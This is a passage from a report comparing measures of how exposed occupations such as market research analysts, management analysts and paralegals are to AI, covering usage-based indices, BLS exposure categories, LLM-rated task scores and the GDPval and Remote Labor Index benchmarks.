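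Ratings that overestimate AI do less harm than ratings that underestimate it. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) changed the ratings of 535 tasks from directly exposed to not exposed, and did the same for 3,149 tasks that the benchmark had rated as exposed with extra software. Its examples include presenting cases to judges and juries, and announcing flight delays. None of the examples had any recorded Claude use, so Anthropic's formula would already have given them 0. The threshold can therefore correct overestimates, but nothing in the formula can correct underestimates. Underestimates are the bigger worry for research-heavy jobs because the ratings describe early-2023 models.

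Massenkoff and McCrory say they made judgement calls at every step, including the threshold and the half weight, but report that the ranking hardly changes under many alternatives. They also found that official US growth projections are 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 points of observed exposure, while β alone shows no such relationship. This mildly supports including usage, although the projections are themselves forecasts.

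These rankings don't account for whether Claude did the work well. Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index report estimated success rates and found that they are lower for tasks that take people longer. Weighting coverage by success changes which jobs look exposed. Claude succeeds at large parts of the work of data entry keyers and database architects, for example. A market study takes days, so the weighting would probably lower the scores of consultants and analysts.

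### What people ask Claude to produce

Counting queries gives a request for one paragraph the same weight as a request for a forty-page report. In its June 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic began classifying conversations by their main output. The figures cover ordinary chats and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work.

Documents and reports were the most common output of work conversations, at 20%, followed by explanations (9%), email drafts (7%), and analyses and summaries (6%). So perhaps a quarter of work conversations produce the kind of thing a junior consultant would hand over, though many of these documents surely involve no research. Documents and reports were also 21% of coursework conversations. Plans and strategies were slightly more often for personal use than for work, and the personal ones included travel itineraries and workout schedules, which is a good reason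 to remove personal use before calculating exposure, as Massenkoff and McCrory did.

The report also rated how much Claude decided for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, than in chat and Cowork. About two thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more to Claude when doing the same kind of work. For example, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article in chat and Cowork took 13 exchanges, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. The gap remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model.

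This matters for research-heavy occupations because a consultant who switches from a chatbot to an agent may go from supervising every paragraph to checking a finished draft. Observed exposure would then rise even if the consultant used AI for the same tasks as before.

Conversations about the tasks of high-paid occupations looked more collaborative. Those about the highest-paid third of occupations had 1.53 times as many turns as those about the lowest-paid third, and Claude wrote 1.34 times as much in each turn. Anthropic interprets this as closer to augmentation than replacement. That may be right, but longer conversations could also reflect harder tasks or users correcting more mistakes.

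### Microsoft's applicability score

Tomlinson and colleagues used about 200,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's free chatbot, from January to September 2024. They matched the conversations to O*NET's 332 "intermediate work activities", such as "Edit written materials or documents". These activities are broader than tasks and apply across occupations.

They also separated what the user wanted from what the AI did. If someone asks for help with a broken computer, the user's activity is resolving a computer problem and the AI's activity is advising others on technology. OpenAI's GPT-4o model summarised both, then decided which of the 332 activities each one matched. The average conversation matched about three activities for the user and six for the AI. Agreement between GPT-4o and human annotators was moderate, at about 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The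 annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.51, since it is often unclear where one activity ends and another begins.

The score for an occupation is

applicability = sum over activities of (covered × completion × scope × weight)

"Covered" is 1 if the activity makes up at least 0.05% of use, and 0 otherwise. Completion is the share of conversations in which the AI finished the user's task, as judged by a model. Scope is the share in which the AI could help with at least a moderate part of the activity. The weight is the activity's importance to the occupation. Tomlinson and colleagues calculate the score separately for users' goals and for the AI's actions, then average the two.

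Here is an invented occupation with three activities:

| Activity | Weight | Covered | Completion | Scope | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | 0.40 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Observing work on site | 0.35 | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Writing reports | 0.25 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Total | 1.00 | | | | 0.24 |

That result doesn't mean AI can do 24% of the job. Tomlinson and colleagues chose the 0.05% threshold to minimize the number of occupations with all or none of their activities covered, and they warn that the scores are more useful for comparing occupations than as absolute amounts.

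Their averages for the groups that contain research-heavy occupations were as follows.

| Group | Includes | Applicability |
|---|---|---|
| Social scientists | Economists, survey researchers | 0.26 |
| Business operations specialists | Management analysts, market research analysts | 0.24 |
| Financial specialists | Financial analysts | 0.23 |
| Lawyers, judges and related workers | Lawyers | 0.17 |
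| Legal support workers | Paralegals | 0.06 |

Media and communication workers scored highest, at 0.38, and even retail sales workers (0.30) scored above all the groups in the table. Much of a shop assistant's work is answering questions and explaining things, which are also common uses of a chatbot. Paralegals' group scored the same as agricultural workers, more likely because few people brought legal work to a free consumer chatbot in 2024, leaving many legal activities below the threshold, than because AI can do so little of that work.

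Microsoft's score has one clear advantage over Anthropic's because it does not use β. Its employment-weighted correlation of 0.73 with the ratings from Eloundou and colleagues is therefore an independent check on those ratings. But Microsoft's data predate research agents and come from a time when Copilot was poor at data analysis. Tomlinson and colleagues themselves say that models have improved dramatically since then.

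### Evidence from agents

*Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) examines "skill" files, which give an AI agent written instructions for a recurring job. For example, a consultant might write one for estimating the size of a market that lists which registers to search and how to check the arithmetic. Writing a skill file suggests a firmer commitment to AI than a chat record does, since a chat may just be someone trying AI once out of curiosity. Many people publish their skill files on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

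Lee and colleagues started with 3.8 million of these files, collected in July 2026, and kept 887,568 after removing duplicates, unusable files and files unrelated to work. They converted each file's description into a vector and measured its similarity to 17,951 O*NET tasks. A task's score is its average similarity to all the descriptions. An occupation's score, called the Agentic Adoption Index, is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by each task's importance.

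Management analysts ranked third of 748 occupations with a score of 0.185, behind computer programmers (0.191) and software testers (0.187). The average was about 0.11. Market research analysts and financial analysts were outside the top 20, so they scored 0.160 or less. This order is nearly the reverse of Anthropic's, and the two rankings have a rank correlation of only 0.256.

Lee and colleagues think the reason is that people build a skill only where an agent can do the work reliably, while chatting takes almost no effort. The way the index is calculated may be a simpler explanation. It averages similarity over every skill, so tasks score higher when their wording resembles a typical skill description, whether or not anyone has written a skill for them. If 1,000 people published excellent skills for one specialised task, each with a similarity of 0.8 to it, and every other skill had a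 similarity of 0.10, the task's average would be only 0.101. A vaguely worded task about analysing data and documenting procedures might score 0.18 with no dedicated skills at all. O*NET describes management analysts' work in much this way, and the seventh place of industrial production managers also suggests that wording matters a lot.

Lee and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different text model and with 53,000 skills from the marketplace of Manus, an agent product, and got similar results. Both checks use the same averaging, so they can't settle this. Counting the skills that closely match each task would be a better test. For now, the consultants' third place is weak evidence that they are delegating more than other analysts.

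Data from agent products are harder to compare. Lee and colleagues point out that studies of usage logs, such as one of OpenAI's programming agent Codex, don't link usage to O*NET tasks. Anthropic's API data are linked to these tasks, but they cover all programmatic use, not only agents. According to Yin and Ogut, computing and mathematical occupations account for 52% of enterprise API conversations, compared with 32% of conversations in Claude's consumer products.

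### Whose work the records capture

Those occupations hold only 3.4% of US jobs, while food preparation workers hold 8.8% and account for 0.7% of conversations. Yin and Ogut argue that scores built on such records mix up how useful AI is for an occupation with how many of its members use that company's product. To separate the two, they rebuilt Anthropic's measure, weighting Eloundou's ratings by each occupation's share of conversations, and then replaced those shares with shares of employment. Statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries had been among the most exposed. After the change, customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers ranked highest, and statistical assistants had fallen 340 places.

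This warning is fair but probably overstates the problem for Anthropic's published ranking, which already had customer service representatives second. In Steele and Cruz's formula, the volume of use matters only for reaching the threshold, so having many programmers among Claude's users can't raise programmers' scores indefinitely. Yin and Ogut's correction also seems to favour large occupations, and size is a poor reason to put cashiers near the top.

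Yin and Ogut's evidence on change over time is more troubling. Between December 2024 and February 2026, 41.8% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the ranking based on Claude conversations, even though the overall rank correlation was 0.85. Yin and Ogut attribute the movement mainly to new kinds of users arriving, for example after the launch of Claude Code. Some of it may also reflect new abilities, since Claude's models improved greatly over those fourteen months. Either way, an analyst occupation's rank in a single release is provisional. Steele and Cruz try to reduce dependence on one company by adding OpenAI's data, but OpenAI's figures cover only O*NET's 41 broadest activities, so they provide little information about individual tasks.

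Matching chats to tasks also introduces errors. *What Work Does Generative AI Do* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) asked a national sample of US workers which tasks they use AI for. According to Yin and Ogut's summary, the 5% of tasks with the most AI use account for 19% of use in the survey but 57% in chat records, and the correlation between the two sources is below 0.4. The classifiers appear to assign too many conversations to generic tasks. More than 15% of OpenAI's chats were assigned to "edit written materials or documents", a task that O*NET lists only for occupations employing 1.6% of workers.

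Consultants are especially easy to misclassify because their work overlaps with many other occupations. A consultant who asks Claude to clean up a spreadsheet, summarise a competitor's accounts and rewrite a slide may look like a statistical assistant, a financial analyst and an editor. Managers are misclassified in a similar way. They made up 23% of respondents to an Anthropic survey of its users, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Observed use is likely to be too high for market research analysts, a category that also covers marketing specialists. It includes requests from people in other jobs, such as a café owner who asks for a comparison of local competitors' prices. The Bureau of Labor Statistics cautions that neither company's measure directly shows whether workers in an occupation used AI, and that both may overrepresent early adopters.

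Usage data may capture little of the AI use at large employers. Anthropic's programmatic data include only API requests that go directly to Anthropic, so they omit a bank's use of Claude through a cloud provider, or a consultancy's use of a competitor's product or a downloadable model on its own servers. Firms with confidential client data have good reasons to choose such arrangements, so these records probably understate AI use at big consultancies, banks and law firms. Public skill files have the same gap, because a consultancy that has spent months writing instructions for its agents has little reason to publish them.

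## How far the rankings agree

Existing rankings place the same research-heavy occupations very differently. Management analysts, for example, rank third of 748 occupations in the index of skill files but are not in Anthropic's top ten. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics dealt with this by combining several measures into one. Other researchers have changed one part of a measure at a time to see which choices matter.

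### The Bureau of Labor Statistics categories

On August 27, 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) rated the AI exposure of each of the 831 occupations in its employment projections as low, moderate, high or very high. It combined five existing measures. Three are theoretical: the ratings by Felten and colleagues, those by Eloundou and colleagues, and a measure by Eisfeldt and colleagues that applies Eloundou's rubric with GPT-3.5. The other two, from Anthropic and Microsoft, are observed measures.

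The five measures have different scales, so BLS converted each to percentile ranks. An occupation's percentile rank is the share of occupations with a strictly lower score on the same measure. Eloundou's team published six scores (α, β and ζ from human raters and the same three from GPT-4), and BLS used the median of the six ranks. The measures don't cover every occupation, so 211 of the 4,155 ranks were missing. BLS estimated each missing rank from the occupation's other ranks and its broad occupational group.

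BLS then calculated the median of each occupation's three theoretical ranks and the median of its two observed ranks, which is the same as their average. In an invented example, an occupation with theoretical ranks of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.70 and observed ranks of 0.97 and 0.75 gets medians of 0.85 and 0.86. A clustering algorithm sorted the occupations into four groups with similar pairs of medians.

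Using medians limits the effect of one outlying measure, but the five measures are not independent. Two of the three theoretical measures use the same rubric, so when they rank an occupation similarly, the median is close to their ranks whatever Felten's rank is. Anthropic's measure also uses Eloundou's β as a filter, so a flaw in the 2023 rubric would affect three of the five measures.

BLS put 206 occupations in the top category, according to The News International's *High-paying jobs booming despite heavy AI exposure* (2026). They include management analysts, data scientists and financial managers, and the article appears to include market research analysts and accountants too. Financial analysts probably belong in this category, since they rank seventh on Anthropic's measure. Paralegals are harder to place, because their group's very low score on Microsoft's measure would lower their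 observed rank.

The top category holds a quarter of all occupations, including human resources specialists and customer service representatives, so it can't be used to tell whether a consultant is more exposed than a call-centre worker. An occupation can also rank fairly high even if Claude does little of its work, because the average occupation scores only 8% on Anthropic's measure, according to Steele and Cruz.

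BLS says its categories only compare occupations with each other, so "very high" is not an absolute level, and "low" doesn't mean that a job is safe. The categories don't forecast employment, wages or productivity, estimate how likely firms are to adopt AI or replace workers, or distinguish automation from augmentation. BLS's projections fit these warnings. TechInformed points out that BLS expects employment of customer service representatives to fall by 5% by 2035 and employment of web developers to grow by nearly 4%, although both are in the top category. In *Employment Projections* (2026), BLS also expects professional, scientific and technical services, the sector that includes consulting, to grow by 8.6%.

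### The model that does the rating

Having people rate thousands of tasks is slow, so most recent indices use a language model instead. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave Eloundou's rubric and the same O*NET tasks to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 to test how much the choice of model matters. Mean exposure was 0.14 with one model and 0.51 with another. According to Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, the models agreed on only 57% to 73% of task labels.

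Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that one model classed 3% of occupations as seriously threatened and another classed 51%. Claude rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini ranked them much lower. In it, Yin says the models' rankings "barely correlate with each other".

*Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2026), a British study, got a more reassuring result on rankings. It combined 44 work activities, which workers rate for importance in a national survey, with 25 broad occupational groups. This gave 1,100 cells, such as writing long documents in a particular group of professions. Nine models from Google, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai each rated every cell by giving a probability for each of the four exposure labels. A worker's score was the average over activities, weighted by how important that worker said each one was.

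The rank correlation between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, with a median of 0.81. But the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, while the models' mean scores varied much less, from 0.29 to 0.46. A cut-off near the middle of the scores turns moderate differences in level into large differences in the count. For example, if one model scores five jobs at 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45, and another scores each of them 0.15 higher, the two rankings are identical, but the first model puts no jobs above 0.5 and the second puts two there.

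The two studies probably differ on rankings because they asked models for different kinds of answer. Yin's models chose one label per task, which allowed only three scores, so much of the ordering is lost when a model rarely uses the top label. Henseke and colleagues tried the original single-label rubric on one of their own models. The agreement between those labels and the same model's probability ratings was only 0.57, lower than between any two of the nine models. The training index by Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, which uses eight marks from 1 to 10, was also very stable across models. Broad groups are easier to rank than hundreds of detailed occupations, so the British figures may somewhat overstate the agreement.

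Henseke and colleagues also measured which changes affect the ranking most. The table gives the reliability of a single rating, on a scale where 1 means the order of the cells is perfectly reproducible.

| What changes | Reliability of the ranking |
|---|---|
| Random seed, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.96 |
| Random seed, GPT-4o | 0.89 |
| Wording of the prompt | 0.85 |
| Version of OpenAI's model | 0.84 |
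| Company that makes the model | 0.76 |
| Version of Google's model | 0.75 |

Switching to a different version of Google's model changed the ranking as much as switching to another company's model. This complicates tracking exposure over time. If researchers update an index by running the old rubric on a newer model, an occupation may move in the ranking because AI has improved or because the rater has changed, and they can't tell which from the index alone.

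Averaging the models' rankings raised reliability from 0.75 for one model to 0.96 for nine. But averaging can't remove errors that all the models share, and they may well share some, since they were trained on much of the same public discussion about AI and jobs. Yin and colleagues call the approach circular because it uses AI to measure AI's own reach.

Some evidence suggests that the rankings reflect more than a bias shared by the models. Henseke and colleagues found that their index correlated about equally with Eloundou's human ratings (0.758) and GPT-4's (0.753). If the models mainly shared a bias, the correlation with GPT-4's ratings should have been clearly higher. The ranking also matched workers' reported use of AI. In the first half of 2024, after adjustment for age, education and other characteristics, 47% of workers in the most exposed fifth of jobs said they used AI software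 at work, compared with 7% in the least exposed fifth. Bick and colleagues, who surveyed US workers about individual tasks, found that exposure scores explain some of the variation in use, but far from all of it.

The four activities that ranked highest on average across the nine models were writing long documents, reading them, keeping up to date and applying new knowledge, which make up a large part of an analyst's job. No model ranked any of them below 19th of the 44 activities, and three were always in the top eight.

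Exact positions were less stable. Information technology professionals ranked second of 78 occupations on average, but anywhere from first to twelfth depending on the model. The survey included 260 of these workers, so a small sample doesn't explain the range. If two professional occupations are within about ten places of each other on a list this long, their order may depend only on which model rated them.

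### The software weight

*Who Counts as Exposed?*, by Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi at MIT, tests what happens when the software weight differs from the usual half. The team had seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, rate all 18,796 O*NET tasks under a rubric for 2026. They published one version that averages the models equally and a calibrated version that gives more weight to models whose ratings fit records of Claude use.

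The table gives the number of US workers, in millions, in occupations that score above 0.5 for each value of the software weight δ. The last column gives the rank correlation between the 2023 scores and the calibrated MIT index.

| δ | 2023 scores (GPT-4) | MIT index, equal weights | MIT index, calibrated | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 | 0.86 |
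| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 | 0.92 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 | 0.92 |

Under the 2023 scores, the choice of δ changes the number of exposed workers more than thirteenfold. It also determines whether the calibrated index gives a higher or lower number than the 2023 scores. The 2023 scores are sensitive to δ because GPT-4 gave 41.4% of tasks a label that depends on extra software or image capabilities. The seven newer models gave such labels to between 12% and 24% of tasks.

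The choice of δ can matter a great deal for a single occupation, such as market research analysts. GPT-4's labels gave them an α of 0 and a β of 0.50, which is possible only if practically every task was labeled as needing extra software. Their 2023 score therefore equals δ, so they tie with the least exposed occupations in the economy when δ is 0 and with the most exposed when it is 1.

It is also risky to interpret β as a share of tasks. Frank and Javadian Sabet (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, say that an occupation's score can be read as the share of its tasks exposed to automation by language models. For market research analysts, that would mean half the tasks, but GPT-4 rated none of them as exposed without extra software and all of them as exposed with it. BLS's method handles this better because the median of the six Eloundou ranks doesn't depend on a single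 value of δ.

In the MIT index the choice hardly matters for this occupation. Its calibrated score with δ at 0.5 is 0.89. If *x* is the share of working time on directly exposed tasks and *y* the share that depends on extra software or images, then

x + 0.5y = 0.89, and x + y cannot exceed 1

so *x* must be at least 0.78. The score is therefore at least 0.78 whatever value of δ anyone prefers. The same calculation for paralegals, who score 0.86, gives at least 0.72. Once raters assume a current agent, these two occupations are highly exposed even if nobody builds any more software.

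### Ratings for 2026 agents

The 2023 ratings assumed a chatbot, while the MIT rubric assumes a leading 2026 model that can plan, browse the web and use ordinary office software with the worker's own login. The model has no custom connection to company databases, but it is close to the kind of research agent that might do the dental software study. The MIT rubric also required raters to split each task into two to five parts and label it by the part that takes the most time, so that a task made up mostly of meetings wouldn't count as exposed just because AI can write the minutes.

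Most occupations scored lower than in 2023. About 65% fell by at least 0.05, and only 7.2% rose by that much.

| Occupation | 2023 score | Calibrated MIT index |
|---|---|---|
| Market research analysts | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Paralegals | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| General pediatricians | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Court reporters | 0.96 | 0.21 |

The average rose in only two of 22 major occupational groups: legal occupations, from 0.49 to 0.60, and business and financial operations, from 0.52 to 0.55. The latter includes management analysts, financial analysts and market researchers. Its average rose by only 0.03, so many occupations in it must have risen little or fallen, and the jump for market research analysts doesn't imply a similar one for consultants.

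Changes in how individual tasks were rated explain much of the pattern. Gathering data on competitors and analysing their prices moved from needing extra software to direct exposure, which makes sense now that agents can browse. Among lawyers' tasks, preparing briefs and opinions also became directly exposed, while presenting cases to judges and juries moved to no exposure. Paralegals do a lot of the preparation but present few cases.

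The size of these movements is less certain than their direction. The MIT team changed the rubric, the models and the prompt at the same time, so it is impossible to say how much of the rise for market research analysts comes from progress in AI. The seven raters are also fairly small models judging the abilities of much larger ones, which may make them too cautious. The fall for court reporters is hard to believe, since software already transcribes speech well. It may come from the rubric's rule that tasks depending mainly on physical presence are not exposed.

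The newer ratings have one clear advantage for comparing desk jobs. The MIT team took only the tasks that the 2023 scores had rated at 0.5 or higher and tested how well each index picked out the ones people use Claude for. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the 2023 scores got 0.543 and the versions of the MIT index got between 0.642 and 0.670. The 2023 scores therefore do little to rank the tasks AI might plausibly do, which include nearly everything an analyst does at a desk.

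Old ratings remain in wide use. BLS notes that the theoretical measures in its categories assume AI capabilities from mid-2023 or earlier. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) observes that Eloundou's team stated the limits of its scores in the original paper, but that others often omit these caveats when they reuse the scores.

Older rankings tend to run in the opposite direction. Henseke and colleagues found that their index of exposure to generative AI had a rank correlation of −0.58 with Frey and Osborne's estimates of computerisation and −0.47 with a measure of exposure to robots. It correlated at 0.75 to 0.80 with other measures of generative AI exposure. Steele and Cruz compared seven exposure measures published since 2020 and found that they tend to be higher for better-paid occupations. A ranking of jobs "at risk from automation" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which technology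 it covers and the year it was made.

### Context and calibration

For each task, the MIT team gave its raters up to five relevant passages from news and research, six facts about the occupation's working conditions, and an instruction to split the task into parts. The team then repeated the ratings without this context. The equally weighted index put 39.0 million workers in occupations above 0.5 with the context and 69.0 million without it. In the calibrated version, adding context moved 136 occupations below 0.5 and none above it.

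Context barely changed how well the index separated tasks with recorded Claude use from those without, so it mostly lowers the scores and affects their order much less. Raters who think concretely about a job will probably give it a lower score, but not necessarily a lower rank. The experiment can't show which of the three kinds of context lowered the scores, since the team added and removed them together.

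To calibrate the ratings, the team weighted the seven models so that their weighted average came as close as possible to Anthropic's observed coverage of each task. About 92% of tasks have no recorded coverage, so the best fit favours whichever model gives the lowest ratings. Qwen3, which gave the lowest, received 51% of the weight, and two other models received none. Calibration reduced the number of workers above 0.5 from 39.0 million to 30.1 million.

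Calibration lowered mean exposure by about a third for the lowest-paid fifth of workers, from 0.127 to 0.086, but by only 15% for the highest-paid fifth, from 0.493 to 0.418. This raises the exposure of well-paid office workers relative to everyone else, partly because they are the people who use Claude. The MIT team recommends the uncalibrated version to anyone who wants to know what AI can do rather than who has adopted it, which seems right. Yin and Ogut found a similar dependence on the user base. When they changed only the platform behind a usage measure, an estimated effect on employment changed by a factor of 1.9.

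Calibration did little to bring the MIT index's order of occupations closer to Anthropic's ranking. The rank correlation with that ranking was 0.70 for the 2023 scores, and it was also 0.70 for the MIT index both before and after calibration. The theoretical and observed rankings broadly agree, but better weights on the same raters cannot remove the remaining disagreement.

### Task weights and the time-saving threshold

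Changing how much each task counts seems to matter less for occupations as a whole. Massenkoff and McCrory reported that weighting tasks by time made little difference to their estimates, and Eloundou's team had found much the same with importance ratings. The weights matter much more for individual workers. The hypothetical consultant from the section on judgements had a β of 0.625. A junior colleague with the same labels, who spends the consultant's 15% of the week for interviews on public research instead, has a β of 0.775.

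The British study's list of 44 activities covers only about a third of working hours. Henseke and colleagues tested different assumptions about the uncovered hours by checking how well the index predicted which workers used AI, again on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The original index scored 0.72. It scored 0.66 when they treated all the uncovered hours as unexposed, and 0.52 when they treated them all as fully exposed. The uncovered hours are therefore probably a mixture of exposed and unexposed work, much like the hours the list covers.

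Changing the required time saving also changes the measured level of exposure but leaves the order mostly intact. The British team counted a task as exposed if AI could save a quarter of the time, instead of the usual half. Raising the threshold to half cut the share of jobs above 0.5 from 29% to 4%, but the two rankings of workers had a correlation of 0.91.

### Which statements about rank hold up

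Occupations built around reading, analysis and writing rank above physical ones in almost every recent index. In the British data, managers, professionals, technicians and clerical workers were on average 37 percentile points above skilled trades, care, sales and manual workers, and the gap was at least 31 points in every model. Some occupations relevant to this report are exceptions. Market research analysts score 0 on GPT-4's 2023 labels if δ is 0, and the group that includes paralegals scored no higher than agricultural workers in Microsoft's 2024 records. Both results are for chatbots from before research agents went on sale, so neither is a good reason to doubt that agents can do much of this work.

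Among individual occupations, the evidence of exposure is strongest for market research analysts. They score at least 0.78 on the calibrated MIT index whatever the software weight, rank fifth on Anthropic's measure and tie for first in Gupta and Kumar's index. Only the skill-file index and the training index disagree. The skill-file index appears to depend heavily on how O*NET words its tasks, and the training index puts these analysts near the average for digital work.

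Paralegals score almost as high in the MIT index, but usage records don't yet support that ranking, perhaps because law firms use specialised products that neither Anthropic nor Microsoft can observe. Management analysts and financial analysts are probably both in the top quarter of occupations. Their order relative to each other and to market research analysts varies by measure, and the gaps are often no larger than the shifts from using a different model as the rater, so there is no good basis for saying that management analysts are more exposed than financial analysts, or the reverse.

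Averaging several measures, as BLS does and as Steele and Cruz do with five, gives a more stable ranking. It can't produce a trustworthy count of exposed workers, because the count depends on the software weight δ and the cut-off, and data can't settle either choice. Estimates of the number of exposed jobs are therefore useful only when reported with the model, year, software weight and cut-off used.

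## Tests of AI on tasks from many occupations

Two tests measure the quality of AI's work across many kinds of work, which ratings and usage records do not. In February 2026, the best model on GDPval, OpenAI's test, produced work at least as good as a professional's 74% of the time. The best model on the Remote Labor Index, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, did so 4% of the time.

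### How GDPval works

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector they looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay. An occupation counted as mostly digital if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its O*NET tasks as digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn $3 trillion a year.

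The 44 occupations in GDPval include several research-heavy ones, such as financial and investment analysts, lawyers, accountants and journalists, but not management analysts, market research analysts or paralegals. Management analysts were probably left out because GDPval covers at most five occupations per sector. In professional, scientific and technical services, those five are software developers, lawyers, accountants, computer and information systems managers, and project management specialists. GDPval therefore has no score for most management consultants.

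Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in total, based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with files attached, and the finished product. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review from the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer who has to prepare a quote in a spreadsheet, using a price list and international standards that the manager must find online. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average, though half of them take four hours or less.

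OpenAI based the published scores on 220 of the tasks, five per occupation. An expert in the occupation receives the request, the files and two or more unlabelled products, and takes over an hour on average to rank the products. OpenAI ran each model three times on every task and had three experts grade each attempt, so a model's score is based on nearly 2,000 comparisons. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, so a single verdict is noisy, but the average is much less noisy.

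The comparisons were not perfectly blind. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name, so experts may have guessed which product came from a model.

### Scores since September 2025

In the first results, from September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win-or-tie rate, at 47.6%. GPT-5 got 38.8% and the older GPT-4o 12.4%. Experts liked Claude's formatting and slide layouts, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. A client paying for a market study should care more about the calculations, so the two models might well rank differently on substance alone. Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about how OpenAI encourages experts to judge like a paying customer and look past superficial qualities.

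Gizmodo's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can already do some work tasks* lists counter and rental clerks, shipping and inventory clerks, sales managers and software developers among the occupations where AI did especially well. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, models did less well in jobs that depend on building relationships slowly, working out what a client really wants, or making judgement calls that go beyond the data. Much of consulting involves this kind of work, although consultants were not in the test. The models did best on tasks that take a professional up to two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer.

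By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had a win-or-tie rate of 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). OpenAI has since released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, so current models almost certainly do better.

OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) tested whether gains on GDPval predict business adoption. It matched the gains to departments within customer firms and compared them with growth in the use of OpenAI's strongest models. Across 19 departments the correlation was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), so the gains account for about 12% of the variation in usage growth between departments. With only 19 departments, a correlation at least that far from zero would arise by chance about 15% of the time, so this is weak evidence that GDPval predicts adoption.

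### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed through Upwork, an online marketplace. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that freelancers spent an average of 28.9 hours on a project, with a median of 11.5. The projects include product animations, architectural plans, 3D models, music and advertisements, along with some data analysis and web applications. The test's developers excluded physical work, work that needs direct contact with the client, and work whose results take a long time to assess, such as improving a website's search ranking.

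The agent gets the client's brief and files. Three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass, a measure comparable to GDPval's win-or-tie rate.

The best agent passed 2.5% of projects when the test came out in October 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised the top score to 4.2% by February 2026. In July, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. These results also predate GPT-6.

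Some of this rise comes from changes to the test setup. The July tests gave agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised each draft until it accepted one or the budget ran out. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others. But a better setup alone doesn't seem to be enough. Brand and Burnham note that Opus 4.5 had already received more time and software than the first agents tested, but still scored only 4%.

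Judging the projects was hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on earlier models, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive AI-generated picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was crude, which a judge would notice only by opening the 3D file. Market studies have the same problem, because a reader who doesn't open the sources can't tell whether the agent counted dentists or dental practices.

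The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for tracking progress, but not for estimating how much work AI can do.

### Documents and spreadsheets compared with video and 3D models

The most obvious difference between the two tests is that most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, while most RLI projects produce something to look at or listen to. Even when agents passed only 2.5% of RLI projects, their successes included report writing and data retrieval, as well as sound effects and logos. This supports the view that agents are much closer to professional standard in research and writing than in multimedia production.

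The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) breaks down the first GDPval results by file type. Claude Opus 4.1 won only 14% of comparisons on plain text, but 45% on Excel files and 48% on PowerPoint presentations. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the plain-text tasks come from different occupations, so the file type may not be the cause. Still, the results suggest that the useful distinction is between ordinary office files, including slides, and work such as animation and 3D design, rather than simply between words and pictures.

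RLI projects take people about four times as long as GDPval tasks, but length explains less about agents' results than one might expect. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less likely to pass the longer RLI projects. Agents struggle to transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can finish in minutes some digital art and coding that takes a person hours. On GDPval, agents' success falls steadily as tasks get longer. That pattern is probably the better guide for analysts, whose work is closer to GDPval's tasks.

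Missing software also explains some of the gap. Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on the Linux computers the agents used, so the agents had to use weaker alternatives. An agent writing a report or building a spreadsheet doesn't have this problem.

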